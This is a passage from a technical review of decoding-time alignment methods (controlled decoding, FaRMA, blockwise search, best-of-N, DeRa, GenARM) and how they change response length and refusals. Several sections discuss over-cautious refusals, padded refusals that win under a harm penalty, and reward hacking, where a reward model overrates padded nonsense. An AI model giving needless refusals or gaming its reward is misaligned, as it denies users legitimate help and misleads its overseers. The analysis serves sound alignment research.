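One likely reason is that the prefix scorers are less accurate than the reward model. On 1,500 test pairs of finished replies, the reward model picked the preferred reply 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance even on finished replies, and decoding requires them to score unfinished ones. Two candidate tokens usually differ less in expected reward than two blocks of 32 tokens do, so the same error does more damage at the token level. Token-level Controlled Decoding also showed no clear gain in Rashid and colleagues' test on HH, where it scored 1.24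 against 1.18 for the unguided model, a difference well within the margin of error.

An early version of the paper tested a reward for safety alone. The reward model used for guidance scored token-level guidance at 1.07 at most, on a scale where the unguided model scores 1. A larger reward model that was not used for guidance scored nine of the ten guided settings below 1, and gave the two with the strongest guidance only 0.84 and 0.73. More weight on a safety reward can evidently make responses less safe, at least as scored by another model. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this result partly to over-optimisation. They gave no response lengths for this test.

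Mudgal and colleagues did measure length in an experiment with two rewards, which bears most directly on whether guidance makes answers terse. The prefix scorer had one output for the HH reward and one for length, and blockwise CD-FUDGE ranked the candidates either by the HH output alone or by a weighted sum of the two. Responses were longer than the reference model's when only the HH reward guided decoding. Adding a negative length reward brought length back to the reference model's level, but the win rate fell.

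So in the one experiment that measured length under a reward for good behaviour, guidance made responses longer. The result doesn't carry over directly to a harm penalty, because the reward mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Helpful replies are often detailed, and reward models trained on such data often favour long answers anyway. The harmlessness part might have shortened responses by itself while the helpfulness part lengthened them by more, and we can't separate the two effects from a single combined score.

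The fall in the win rate also has several possible explanations. The longer replies may have been better, or PaLM 2-L may have favored length regardless of quality. Adding any second reward also leaves less room to select on the first. An earlier draft supports this last explanation, because it describes adding a positive length reward, which lengthened responses and also lowered the win rate. If the judge had mostly rewarded length, the win rate should have gone up.

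The win rate is also a poor measure of harm. The judge's instructions were to decide which reply was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", with no mention of harmlessness. A terse refusal would probably lose even when refusing was right.

### The average ending or the best one

Rashid and colleagues object to the definition of V. They give an example with two openings. After the first, the reference model is equally likely to write an answer with reward 6 or one with reward −6. After the second, it always writes an answer with reward 4. Controlled Decoding assigns the first opening a value of 0 and the second a value of 4, so it steers away from the only opening that can lead to the best answer. They argue that guidance is meant to improve on the reference model, so the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on what that model would do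 next.

FaRMA, their alternative, scores a prefix by its best possible completion, which makes the first opening worth 6. Searching all completions is impossible, but the best completion of a prefix is also the best completion of one of its one-token extensions. It is therefore enough to require

V(prefix) = maximum over next tokens v of V(prefix + v)

Training alternates between two steps. The first applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of finished answers. The second takes prefixes from preferred answers and penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training ensures that no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best answer.

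Taking this maximum is practical because FaRMA scores all next tokens in one run, which also makes decoding faster. FaRMA took 5 minutes to generate fifty HH replies, compared with 27 for Controlled Decoding and 2 for the unguided model. Its average reward was 1.80, close to the averages for models retrained with DPO (1.73) and PPO (1.92). A version with a reward model half the size scored 1.41. The margins of error are around 0.2, so only the gain over the unguided model is reasonably clear.

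The objection is partly right. Under the exact solution g, the value of a prefix is neither the average nor the maximum but

(1/w) · log(average of exp(w · r))

where the average again runs over the reference model's completions. *PITA* (2025), which guides decoding with preference data, uses this quantity under the name of the optimal soft value. As w approaches zero it becomes the ordinary average, and as w grows it approaches the best reward. In the example, the first opening is worth 1.70 at w = 0.1, 4.00 at w = 0.34 and 5.31 at w = 1. Above a weight of about 0.34 the exact rule agrees with FaRMA about which opening is better, and below it the rule agrees with Controlled Decoding. At every weight the value depends on the reference model, so that dependence is not in itself a mistake.

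The exact value also assumes perfect guidance for the rest of the answer. *Collab* (2025), which presents a method for combining several language models, notes that nobody has the optimal values in practice and that existing methods approximate them. If the reference model will write the rest unguided, the average is the correct forecast, so the first opening earns 0 on average and the second earns 4. With imperfect guidance, the first opening earns more than the second on average only if the decoder finds the good ending more than five times out of six, because 6 · (5/6) − 6 · (1/6) = 4. Mudgal and colleagues' scorers picked the better of two replies 63% of the time. The 12-point gap between the good and bad endings would be much easier to detect than the gaps in their test pairs, but the 63% figure is a reason not to assume that later guidance will make up for a risky opening.

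The choice between average and maximum could have a large effect on length when the reward covers harm. Suppose the prompt is a delicate medical question. The reference model opens with "Sorry" or "Sure" equally often. "Sorry" leads to a refusal of 12 tokens with reward 4. "Sure" leads to an answer of 150 tokens, which is either careful and useful (reward 6) or dangerous (reward −6). At w = 1, the value of "Sure" determines how the answer starts:

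| How the decoder values "Sure" | Value | Chance of opening with "Sure" | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 50% | 81 |
| Average ending | 0 | 2% | 14 |
| Exact value | 5.31 | 79% | 121 |
| Best ending | 6 | 88% | 134 |

With the average, the decoder almost always refuses, although a better answer exists and later guidance might reach it. This is one way token-level guidance could produce short, safe answers of little use even when the reward doesn't favor short text. The numbers are invented, and no experiment has tested this mechanism directly. The best-ending rule has the opposite fault because it gives the dangerous answer no weight. If the scorer later gives the two endings the same score, 44% of responses would be dangerous.

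A decoder that values a prefix by its best possible ending should also be slower to stop. Stopping has one certain outcome, while continuing is valued by the best of many possible endings, including ones the scorer overrates. The lengths implied by Rashid's call counts fit this prediction on HH, where FaRMA's replies were longer than Controlled Decoding's, but not on Reddit summaries, where they were shorter.

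The dependence on the reference model seems to do little harm in one respect. Mudgal and colleagues used a CD-Q scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS to guide the larger PaLM 2-XS, without retraining the scorer, and blockwise guidance performed about as well as best-of-N. The two models belong to the same family, so they may tend to finish responses in similar ways.

### More search at the start

The "Sorry" or "Sure" example suggests that the opening matters most for harm. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) build on that idea in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. Their method works like blockwise Controlled Decoding, but the number of candidates can vary from block to block. Replies have up to four blocks of 32 tokens. A uniform schedule samples 30 candidates for each block, a decaying one samples 64, 32, 16 and 8, and a growing one reverses that order. Over four blocks, all three sample the same total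 number of blocks as best-of-N with N = 30.

If the reference model opens with a refusal 2% of the time, the chance that at least one sample is a refusal is 15% with 8 samples, 45% with 30 and 73% with 64. The decaying schedule therefore makes it much more likely that the reward model has a refusal to score while the reply is still undecided. Quamar and colleagues found that reward scores varied most among candidates for the first block, and that the variance had fallen by more than 75% by the fourth block.

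They used an existing reward model for general preferences in the harmlessness tests and did not train a prefix scorer. On 50 prompts, the reward model's score after the first block had a correlation of 0.51 with its final score, rising to 0.97 after the third. That is more encouraging than Rashid and colleagues' finding that a reward model ranked fragments no better than chance. However, it shows only that the model's early score predicts its own later score, and by the third block the two scores cover mostly the same text.

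GPT-4.1 compared guided with unguided replies on two sets of 300 prompts. Averaged over the eight language models in the study, the guided replies won this often:

| Method | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (N = 30) | 70.5% | 79.1% |
| Blockwise, growing | 72.5% | 83.3% |
| Blockwise, uniform | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Blockwise, decaying | 76.9% | 87.5% |

The figures for the growing and decaying schedules average three variants of each. Searching harder at the start beats searching harder at the end by about four points on both sets. It beats the uniform schedule by only one or two points, so most of the advantage over best-of-N comes from working in blocks rather than from the choice of schedule.

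Quamar and colleagues found this advantage when comparing methods at equal compute. Mudgal and colleagues, whose blockwise method fell short of best-of-N on the HH reward, compared methods at equal KL divergence, so the two results need not conflict. By the formula above, choosing the best of 30 four times allows up to 9.7 nats of divergence, compared with 2.4 for choosing once. Blockwise search may win more often partly because it moves further from the reference model.

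Quamar and colleagues report no response lengths, and their cap of 128 tokens would have hidden most increases. Their judge rated replies "solely based on how harmless and non-toxic their content is", so a one-line refusal could win every comparison on a harmful prompt. The sample replies show no consistent effect on length. Asked how to hack someone's computer, the guided model answers in 28 words and the unguided one in 48. On a question about phishing, the guided reply condemns the practice, moves on to security advice and breaks off in mid-sentence, apparently at the cap.

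## Best-of-N: whole answers and reward models that favour long ones

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N complete answers, needs no prefix scorer. Its effect on length therefore depends only on the answers the reference model generates and how the reward model scores them.

### N in place of a weight

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a formula for the distribution that best-of-N samples from. Let F(y) be the chance that one answer from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same reward,

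P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the chance that none of the N answers scores higher than y. The second removes the cases where they all score below y, in which case y was not among them.

In the three-answer example from the first section, the 250-token answer has the highest reward and a reference probability of 30%. With N = 4, it appears at least once among the samples 76% of the time, and mean length rises from 124 tokens to 209. A reward weight of w = 1.9 gives almost the same mean, 210. For N = 2, the corresponding weight is about 0.9.

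The effect of N, unlike that of w, depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them does not change the chosen answer.

Beirami and colleagues show that the usual formula for the drift of best-of-N, which the previous section applied to single blocks, is only an upper bound:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

In the example, best-of-4 drifts by 0.49 nats, against a bound of 0.64. The drift never exceeds 1.20 nats, however large N is, while the bound keeps growing. The bound is close to the actual drift when the reference model rarely writes the same answer twice, and loose when one answer dominates. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap at N = 20. The bound is probably loose for stock refusals too.

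Best-of-N also gets nearly as much reward as possible for its drift. In the example, best-of-4 reaches a mean reward of 1.760 at a KL divergence of 0.49 nats, where the highest any method could reach is 1.763. Yang and colleagues prove that if a method stays within the same limit on KL divergence and its reward is ε below the optimum, it diverges from the optimal solution by at most w · ε nats. That is about 0.006 nats in the example, so best-of-N should produce answers of much the same length as g. More drift has diminishing returns, since the gain in reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof of this limit.

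These results concern the reward model's score, which may not match what people prefer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate under true preferences, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. Earlier theory had found best-of-N suboptimal when judged by expected true reward instead of win rate. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

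### What selection can do to length

Like blockwise search, best-of-N never changes the probability of the end token. It can favour the reference model's shorter or longer answers, but it can't cut an answer off or write one the reference model would not have written. It can return an answer with reference probability p only if that answer is among the N samples, so it returns that answer with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.

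The table shows this limit for an answer with a reference probability of 1%. The last two columns give the most extreme mean lengths that selection could produce from the earlier reference model, which has a constant 1% chance of stopping at each token and a mean length of 100 tokens.

| N | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate by the reward model, at most | Probability of a 1% answer, at most | Mean length if the shortest always wins | Mean length if the longest always wins |
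|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% | 25 | 208 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 95% | 18% | 5 | 358 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 63% | 2 | 517 |

If the reference model writes a terse refusal 1% of the time, best-of-4 can return it at most 4% of the time, however large the harm penalty. Token-level guidance with a large enough weight could make the same refusal almost certain. Reward hacking depends on N for the same reason. If 1% of answers are padded nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else, best-of-4 returns nonsense 4% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time.

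Real reward models don't rank purely by length. As a rough guide, suppose that rewards and lengths for a given prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Best-of-N then shifts mean length by

ρ × (standard deviation of length) × e_N

where e_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.0 for N = 4, 1.9 for N = 20 and 2.5 for N = 100. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 60 tokens, best-of-20 would make answers about 34 tokens longer.

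### Do reward models favour long answers?

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the HH data and used it to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned language model. Longer answers tended to get clearly higher scores. Shen and colleagues suggest that labellers may favour longer answers, which would teach the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

Later tests on HH data support this. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used data in which labellers preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A standard reward model built on Gemma2-9B agreed with the labellers on 81% of those pairs, but on only 48% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the figures were 81% and 57%.

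Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve of reward against length. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Such a reward model gives very short answers lower scores but scores answers of 150 and 300 tokens about the same.

Newer reward models are less consistent. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones that rank near the top of a standard benchmark. They calculated a pooled correlation between reward and length across answers to many prompts, and a within-prompt correlation across 64 answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

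| Reward model | Pooled | Within prompt, general requests | Within prompt, maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figures are the relevant ones. They are much smaller than the pooled figures, though the comparison is approximate because the pooled figures come from a different dataset and use rank correlation. Using the formula above, we can estimate that best-of-64 would lengthen answers to general requests by about 0.3 standard deviations with Skywork-Llama-8B and shorten them by about 0.1 with AllenAI-Llama-8B.

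In another test, the recent models penalised long answers. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length. For DeBERTa, expanding the correct solution raised the rate from 50% to 84%. For all four recent models it lowered the rate, most sharply for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 81% to 56%. Developers trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The recent models may also score detail higher and padding lower, which would fit both the small positive correlations on general requests and the penalty for expanded solutions.

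### Correcting for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token. Another method, ODIN, trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, with the aim of keeping them separate. Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, allows for a nonlinear relationship between reward and length. It starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. It then trains the reward model further on the preference pairs, penalising any correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps.

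Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting reward models using best-of-8. GPT-4 judged the chosen answers against answers from the unguided model.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: mean length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B: win rate | Gemma2-9B: mean length (tokens) | Gemma2-9B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 148 | 73.8% | 179 | 65.8% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 144 | 74.5% | 158 | 65.6% |
| ODIN | 115 | 75.6% | 168 | 65.2% |
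| FiMi-RM | 125 | 76.4% | 123 | 67.8% |

Best-of-8 chose answers that were 16% shorter with FiMi-RM than with the standard reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, and 31% shorter on Gemma2-9B. The win rate rose by two or three points, even without adjusting for length, so the extra tokens in the standard model's choices seem to have added little value. The comparison doesn't include the length of the unguided model's answers, so it doesn't show whether best-of-8 made answers longer or shorter overall.

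A length correction can look successful and still fail under best-of-N. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. On general requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But the within-prompt correlations of the four recent reward models all ended up negative, between −0.07 and −0.23. We would expect this if length and reward are more strongly related across prompts than within them, because the method then subtracts too much. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correction changes the estimated length of the best-of-64 answer from 0.2 standard deviations above average to 0.5 below. On maths problems, the method instead raised the within-prompt correlations, to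 between 0.07 and 0.15 for the recent models.

Fein and colleagues' own correction adjusts the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations over long answers and over short ones, and take the difference as a direction associated with length. Removing the component along that direction from the activations of new answers reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation on general requests from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of DeBERTa.

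Penalising length can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The largest penalty cut mean length from 204 tokens to 170. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but the share of correct answers to open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, training left accuracy and confidence unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already lowers reward-model scores.

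They also cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a model trained with a length penalty came to give over-cautious refusals. That observation is qualitative, with no comparison to a model trained without the penalty. Both experiments retrained the language model, so best-of-N, which leaves it unchanged, may behave differently.

### Does the bias prevent terse answers?

A reward model that favours long answers might counteract a harm penalty that favours short ones. Suppose that the reference model can respond to a delicate medical question in three ways, and that this reward model adds one point to any answer of 150 tokens.

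| Answer | Tokens | Reward without length bias | Reward with length bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse refusal | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded refusal | 150 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful, useful answer | 150 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the N candidates include only the terse refusal and the useful answer, the useful one wins when its reward exceeds its harm score multiplied by the harm penalty λ. This requires λ below 1 without length bias and below 2 with it, so the bias prevents a terse answer only when λ is between 1 and 2. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of candidates, raising λ has the same effect as lowering the weight on helpfulness. At a very large λ, the reward does little more than break ties between equally harmless answers.

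The protection disappears if a padded refusal is among the candidates. It gets the same length bonus as the useful answer, so the useful answer wins only when λ is below 1, as it would without the bias. At λ = 1.5, best-of-N returns the padded refusal, which is 150 tokens of apology and general advice. Mean length would look normal even though the answer is no more useful than the terse refusal. A larger N makes this failure more likely. If the reference model writes padded refusals 5% of the time, at least one appears among 4 candidates 19% of the time and among 20 candidates 64% of the time.

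These numbers are invented, but Zhao and colleagues' curve suggests the problem is realistic. If the length bonus stops growing at about 100 tokens, a refusal needs only a paragraph of padding to get the full bonus. The recent reward models offer even less protection, because their within-prompt correlations are weak and a badly fitted correction can make those correlations negative.

The within-prompt correlations also come from general requests and maths problems, where refusing rarely makes sense. On harmful prompts, labellers may often have preferred a short refusal to a long, dangerous answer. A reward model trained on those choices could favour short answers on the same prompts where a harm penalty already favours them.

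## Decoding-time realignment and GenARM: mixing two language models

Best-of-N and the methods before it use a separate model to score text, while decoding-time realignment (DeRa) and GenARM take the reward from a second language model. This second model gives a probability to every possible next token, including the end token, so its tendency to stop early or late affects the output at every step.

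### Changing the KL coefficient without retraining

Developers who fine-tune a model on a reward have to choose the KL coefficient β in advance, and trying another value normally means training again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by mixing the reference model with a single aligned model, meaning one that developers have already fine-tuned. If the fine-tuning reached its optimum, the aligned model's distribution a is the general solution from the first section:

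a(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives

r(y)/β = log a(y) − log p(y) + log Z

The two models' probabilities therefore reveal the reward, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Training with a KL coefficient of β/w instead of β would multiply p(y) by exp(w · r(y)/β). Substituting the line above and dropping the constant gives

p(y) · (a(y)/p(y))^w = p(y)^(1−w) · a(y)^w

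which only needs rescaling to add up to 1. The reward is now the difference between two log-probabilities, and w is its weight. (Liu, Guo and colleagues call it λ.) DeRa applies the same formula to each token:

probability of v ∝ p(v | prefix)^(1−w) · a(v | prefix)^w

The software adds w times the aligned model's logits to (1 − w) times the reference model's, then applies a softmax to the sum. Running both models doubles the decoding time and memory.

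The mixture is the reference model at w = 0 and the aligned model at w = 1. Values in between correspond to a larger KL coefficient β, so w = 0.5 imitates training with β doubled. Values above 1 correspond to a smaller β and exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. Liu, Guo and colleagues illustrate this by asking the chat model Zephyr-7B for help making a fake credit card. At w = 0 the model gives instructions. At 1/6 it condemns the crime but still offers a general overview, and at 1 it warns against the idea. At 10 it still warns, but words start to run together.

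### Why DeRa misjudges when to stop

The token-level rule is exact at w = 0 and w = 1. At other weights, the exact next-token probability includes a lookahead factor, the sum of p^(1−w) · a^w over all the ways to finish the response. DeRa in effect sets this factor to 1. By standard inequalities, the true factor is at most 1 when w is between 0 and 1. When w is above 1, the factor is at least 1 and has no upper limit, so the error can be much bigger.

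The factor is exactly 1 for the end token because nothing follows it. At the same prefix, DeRa is therefore less likely to stop than a perfectly retrained model when w is between 0 and 1, and more likely to stop when w is above 1.

An example with only two options, continuing or ending, shows the size of the effect. The reference model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token. The aligned model, which has learned to refuse briefly, has a 5% chance. DeRa interpolates between the logarithms of the two models' odds of stopping:

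| Reward weight w | Chance of stopping under DeRa | Mean length under DeRa (tokens) | Mean length under the exact solution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 67 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 44 | 33 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 10.7% | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 21.5% | 5 | 11 |

A second model that writes short responses shortens the mixture's responses, and at w = 2 they are shorter than either model's. One that writes long responses has the opposite effect. If the aligned model has only a 0.5% chance of stopping at each token, the mean length under DeRa, calculated rather than measured, is 141 tokens at w = 0.5 and 401 at w = 2.

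### Length as the reward

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested DeRa with a reward that depends only on length. They fine-tuned the language model T5-small to summarise news articles, then trained it with PPO to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. The reward was 0 for a summary in that range and −1 for any other. They also retrained the model at several KL coefficients for comparison.

As w rose, more summaries fell in the rewarded range, and the distribution of lengths looked similar for DeRa and the retrained models. But PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from both methods to the reference model's less often as w increased. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that a model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length.

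In a second test, on Reddit summaries, the researchers trained a model with β = 0.1 and a learned reward, then tried weights from 0.5 to 10. Weights above 1 gave a higher win rate with DeRa, and retraining confirmed this. They also measured how often a model gave the better of two human-ranked summaries a higher average log-probability. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as the weight increased. DeRa seems good enough to find promising KL coefficients, but less reliable as a substitute for retraining at large weights.

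Zephyr-7B scored best on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with w close to 1. A model retrained to match w = 0.5 kept most of the benefit on MT-Bench, scoring 7.23 out of 10 against 7.37 for the original, and did better at maths.

### Measured lengths at each weight

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurements of length against w. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and trained an added layer on short solutions to maths problems. They then ran the model with and without this layer and mixed the two sets of outputs using DeRa's formula. Responses were capped at 16,384 tokens.

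| Reward weight w | MATH-500: mean length (tokens) | MATH-500: accuracy | AIME 2024: mean length (tokens) | AIME 2024: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 3,925 | 89.0% | 11,224 | 55.0% |
| 0 | 3,667 | 87.8% | 10,576 | 51.7% |
| 0.25 | 3,073 | 88.0% | 9,942 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 2,291 | 86.4% | 8,718 | 42.9% |
| 0.75 | 480 | 70.9% | 712 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 440 | 70.4% | 619 | 11.3% |
| 1.25 | 443 | 65.0% | 616 | 7.5% |

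On MATH-500, length fell by about a third between w = 0 and w = 0.5, then by almost four fifths between 0.5 and 0.75. On AIME, a harder competition test, the second drop was steeper, and most of the accuracy was lost too. A negative weight, which pushes the output away from the short solutions, made answers longer and slightly more accurate on MATH-500.

The sudden drop probably comes from how the answer begins. In the sample solutions, the model opens with a long reasoning passage at w = 0.5 and goes straight to the solution at w = 1. If the original model opened with reasoning 99.9% of the time and the version with the added layer did so 0.1% of the time, the mixture would do so 97% of the time at w = 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.75. Refusals could behave the same way, as in the earlier "Sorry" or "Sure" example, so a small change in w could cause a large change in mean length.

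Shorter answers can be more accurate. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B-parameter model to imitate mixtures of itself and DeepScaleR, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. DeepScaleR was more concise and more accurate than the original. At w = 1.5, mean length on MATH-500 fell from 4,699 tokens to 2,982, while accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.2%. At w = 10, mean length fell further to 2,713 tokens, but accuracy dropped back to 81.6%.

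Mixing in a model trained on general preferences probably has the opposite effect, making answers longer. Zhu and colleagues ran DeRa at w = 2 with chat models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which also gives a length-controlled rate that adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the raw rate rose from 15.0% for the aligned model to 25.7%, and the length-controlled rate rose from 20.2% to 28.6%. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The larger rise in the raw rate suggests that answers got longer, but the paper gives no lengths for these models. Both rates fell for two smaller models, but the paper gives identical figures for both models, which may be a copying error.

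### Evidence on refusals

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, apply the same arithmetic across model sizes. They subtract the raw outputs of a small untuned model from those of its tuned version, then add the difference to the raw outputs of a larger untuned model. Guiding the untuned 13B-parameter Llama 2 model with the 7B chat model cut the share of toxic continuations on one test from 70.4% to 0.1%.

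Liu, Han and colleagues also varied the weight from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. Truthfulness rose throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at w = 0.4. They suggest that too much tuning makes the model decline to answer more often. The token "provide" was among those whose probability increased most, typically in the phrase "I cannot provide", which is some evidence that mixing transfers a tendency to refuse. The loss of informativeness was small at w = 1, where 91.4% of answers were still informative, compared with 90.7% for the untuned model.

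### GenARM: a reward for every next token

GenARM trains the second language model specifically as a reward model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, call it an autoregressive reward model. If h is its next-token distribution, the reward of a response is

r(y) = sum over tokens of log h(token | prefix)

Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of finished responses, with this sum multiplied by a constant β_r. The reward model learns to give preferred responses a higher total log-probability, and the sum automatically supplies a score for each token. The loss doesn't involve the reference model, so the same reward model can guide different language models. The decoding rule is

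probability of v ∝ p(v | prefix) · h(v | prefix)^w

GenARM runs each model once per token. It generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, slightly faster than ARGS, while a method that extends every candidate before scoring it took 131 seconds.

Unlike DeRa, GenARM does not subtract the reference model's log-probability from the reward. If the second model were an exact copy of the reference model, DeRa would change nothing, but GenARM at w = 1 would square every probability and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the only options were to end or continue, a 30% chance of ending would become 16%, and a 70% chance would become 84%. GenARM can therefore change when answers end even if the reward model gives ending the same probability as the reference model does.

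Xu and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can lead to any distribution that an ordinary whole-answer reward can. For any reward r, there is a distribution that gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The logarithm of that probability equals r(y) minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so using it as the reward gives the same optimal solution. Any distribution over responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible language model can represent this one.

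However, the proof concerns distributions over whole responses, while the decoding rule rescales at every token. In the three-answer example from the first section, the reward model in the proof gives "Sorry" a probability of 9%. Multiplying by the reference model's 10% and rescaling gives a 1.1% chance of opening with "Sorry", compared with 2.5% in the exact solution. Token-level decoding would be exact if h were proportional to the exact next-token probability divided by the reference model's. But minimizing the training loss doesn't generally produce that h, so the theorem shows that the reward is expressive enough without showing that GenARM's output follows the optimal distribution.

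Xu and colleagues repeated the ARGS experiment on HH-RLHF, with the same reference model and a cap of 128 tokens. GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS in 65% of comparisons and ARGS in 26%. GenARM won 48% of comparisons against DPO and lost 45%. Using a 7B reward model to guide a 70B language model recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the 70B model with DPO.

Xu and colleagues published no mean response lengths. They found that ARGS produced gibberish in longer answers at w = 1.5, so they lowered its weight to 0.4. Against GPT-4, best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than GenARM but a lower raw win rate. Xu and colleagues explain that best-of-16's answers were much shorter than GPT-4's, which suggests that GenARM's answers were longer than best-of-16's.

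### Setting helpfulness and harmlessness at run time

With one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, the rule becomes

probability of v ∝ p(v | prefix) · h_help(v | prefix)^w_help · h_harm(v | prefix)^w_harm

A user can change the two weights without retraining anything. Xu and colleagues guided Alpaca-7B with reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They raised w_help from 0 to 1 while lowering w_harm from 5 to 0.

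Equal weights can give the two reward models unequal influence, because the constant β_r was 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. If both reward models fit their data, a weight of 1 multiplies the Bradley–Terry reward by 2 for helpfulness and by 100 for harmlessness.

GPT-4 compared the results with Alpaca-7B's own answers on 500 prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Xu and colleagues plot the two win rates against each other. GenARM's trade-off curve is better than the one from averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models, and about as good as the one from repeating reinforcement learning for each pair of weights. In one example, a user asks how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explains how, and one trained only for harmlessness refuses. GenARM with equal weights advises against it and suggests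 a parody account.

Xu and colleagues did not measure how length changes along the curve, but the formula shows how it could. Suppose the reply so far is a one-line refusal, and the chance of ending there is 20% under the reference model, 10% under the helpfulness model and 60% under the harmlessness model. The mixture's chance of ending is then 3% with all the weight on helpfulness (1 and 0), 19% halfway (0.5 and 2.5) and 65% with all the weight on harmlessness (0 and 5).

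Later methods combine the rewards differently. PARM, which *UniARM* (2026) describes and builds on, replaces the separate reward models with a single model that takes the user's weights as input. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) subtracts the reference model's log-probability from PARM's, which brings back the difference that DeRa uses.

### Using the aligned model only where it matters

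DeRa and GenARM apply the second model at every token, which may be unnecessary. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that the KL divergence between an aligned version of Llama 3 and its reference model was high for the first tokens of a response and then fell sharply. Preference data show a similar pattern. A reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response scored 76.4% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full responses.

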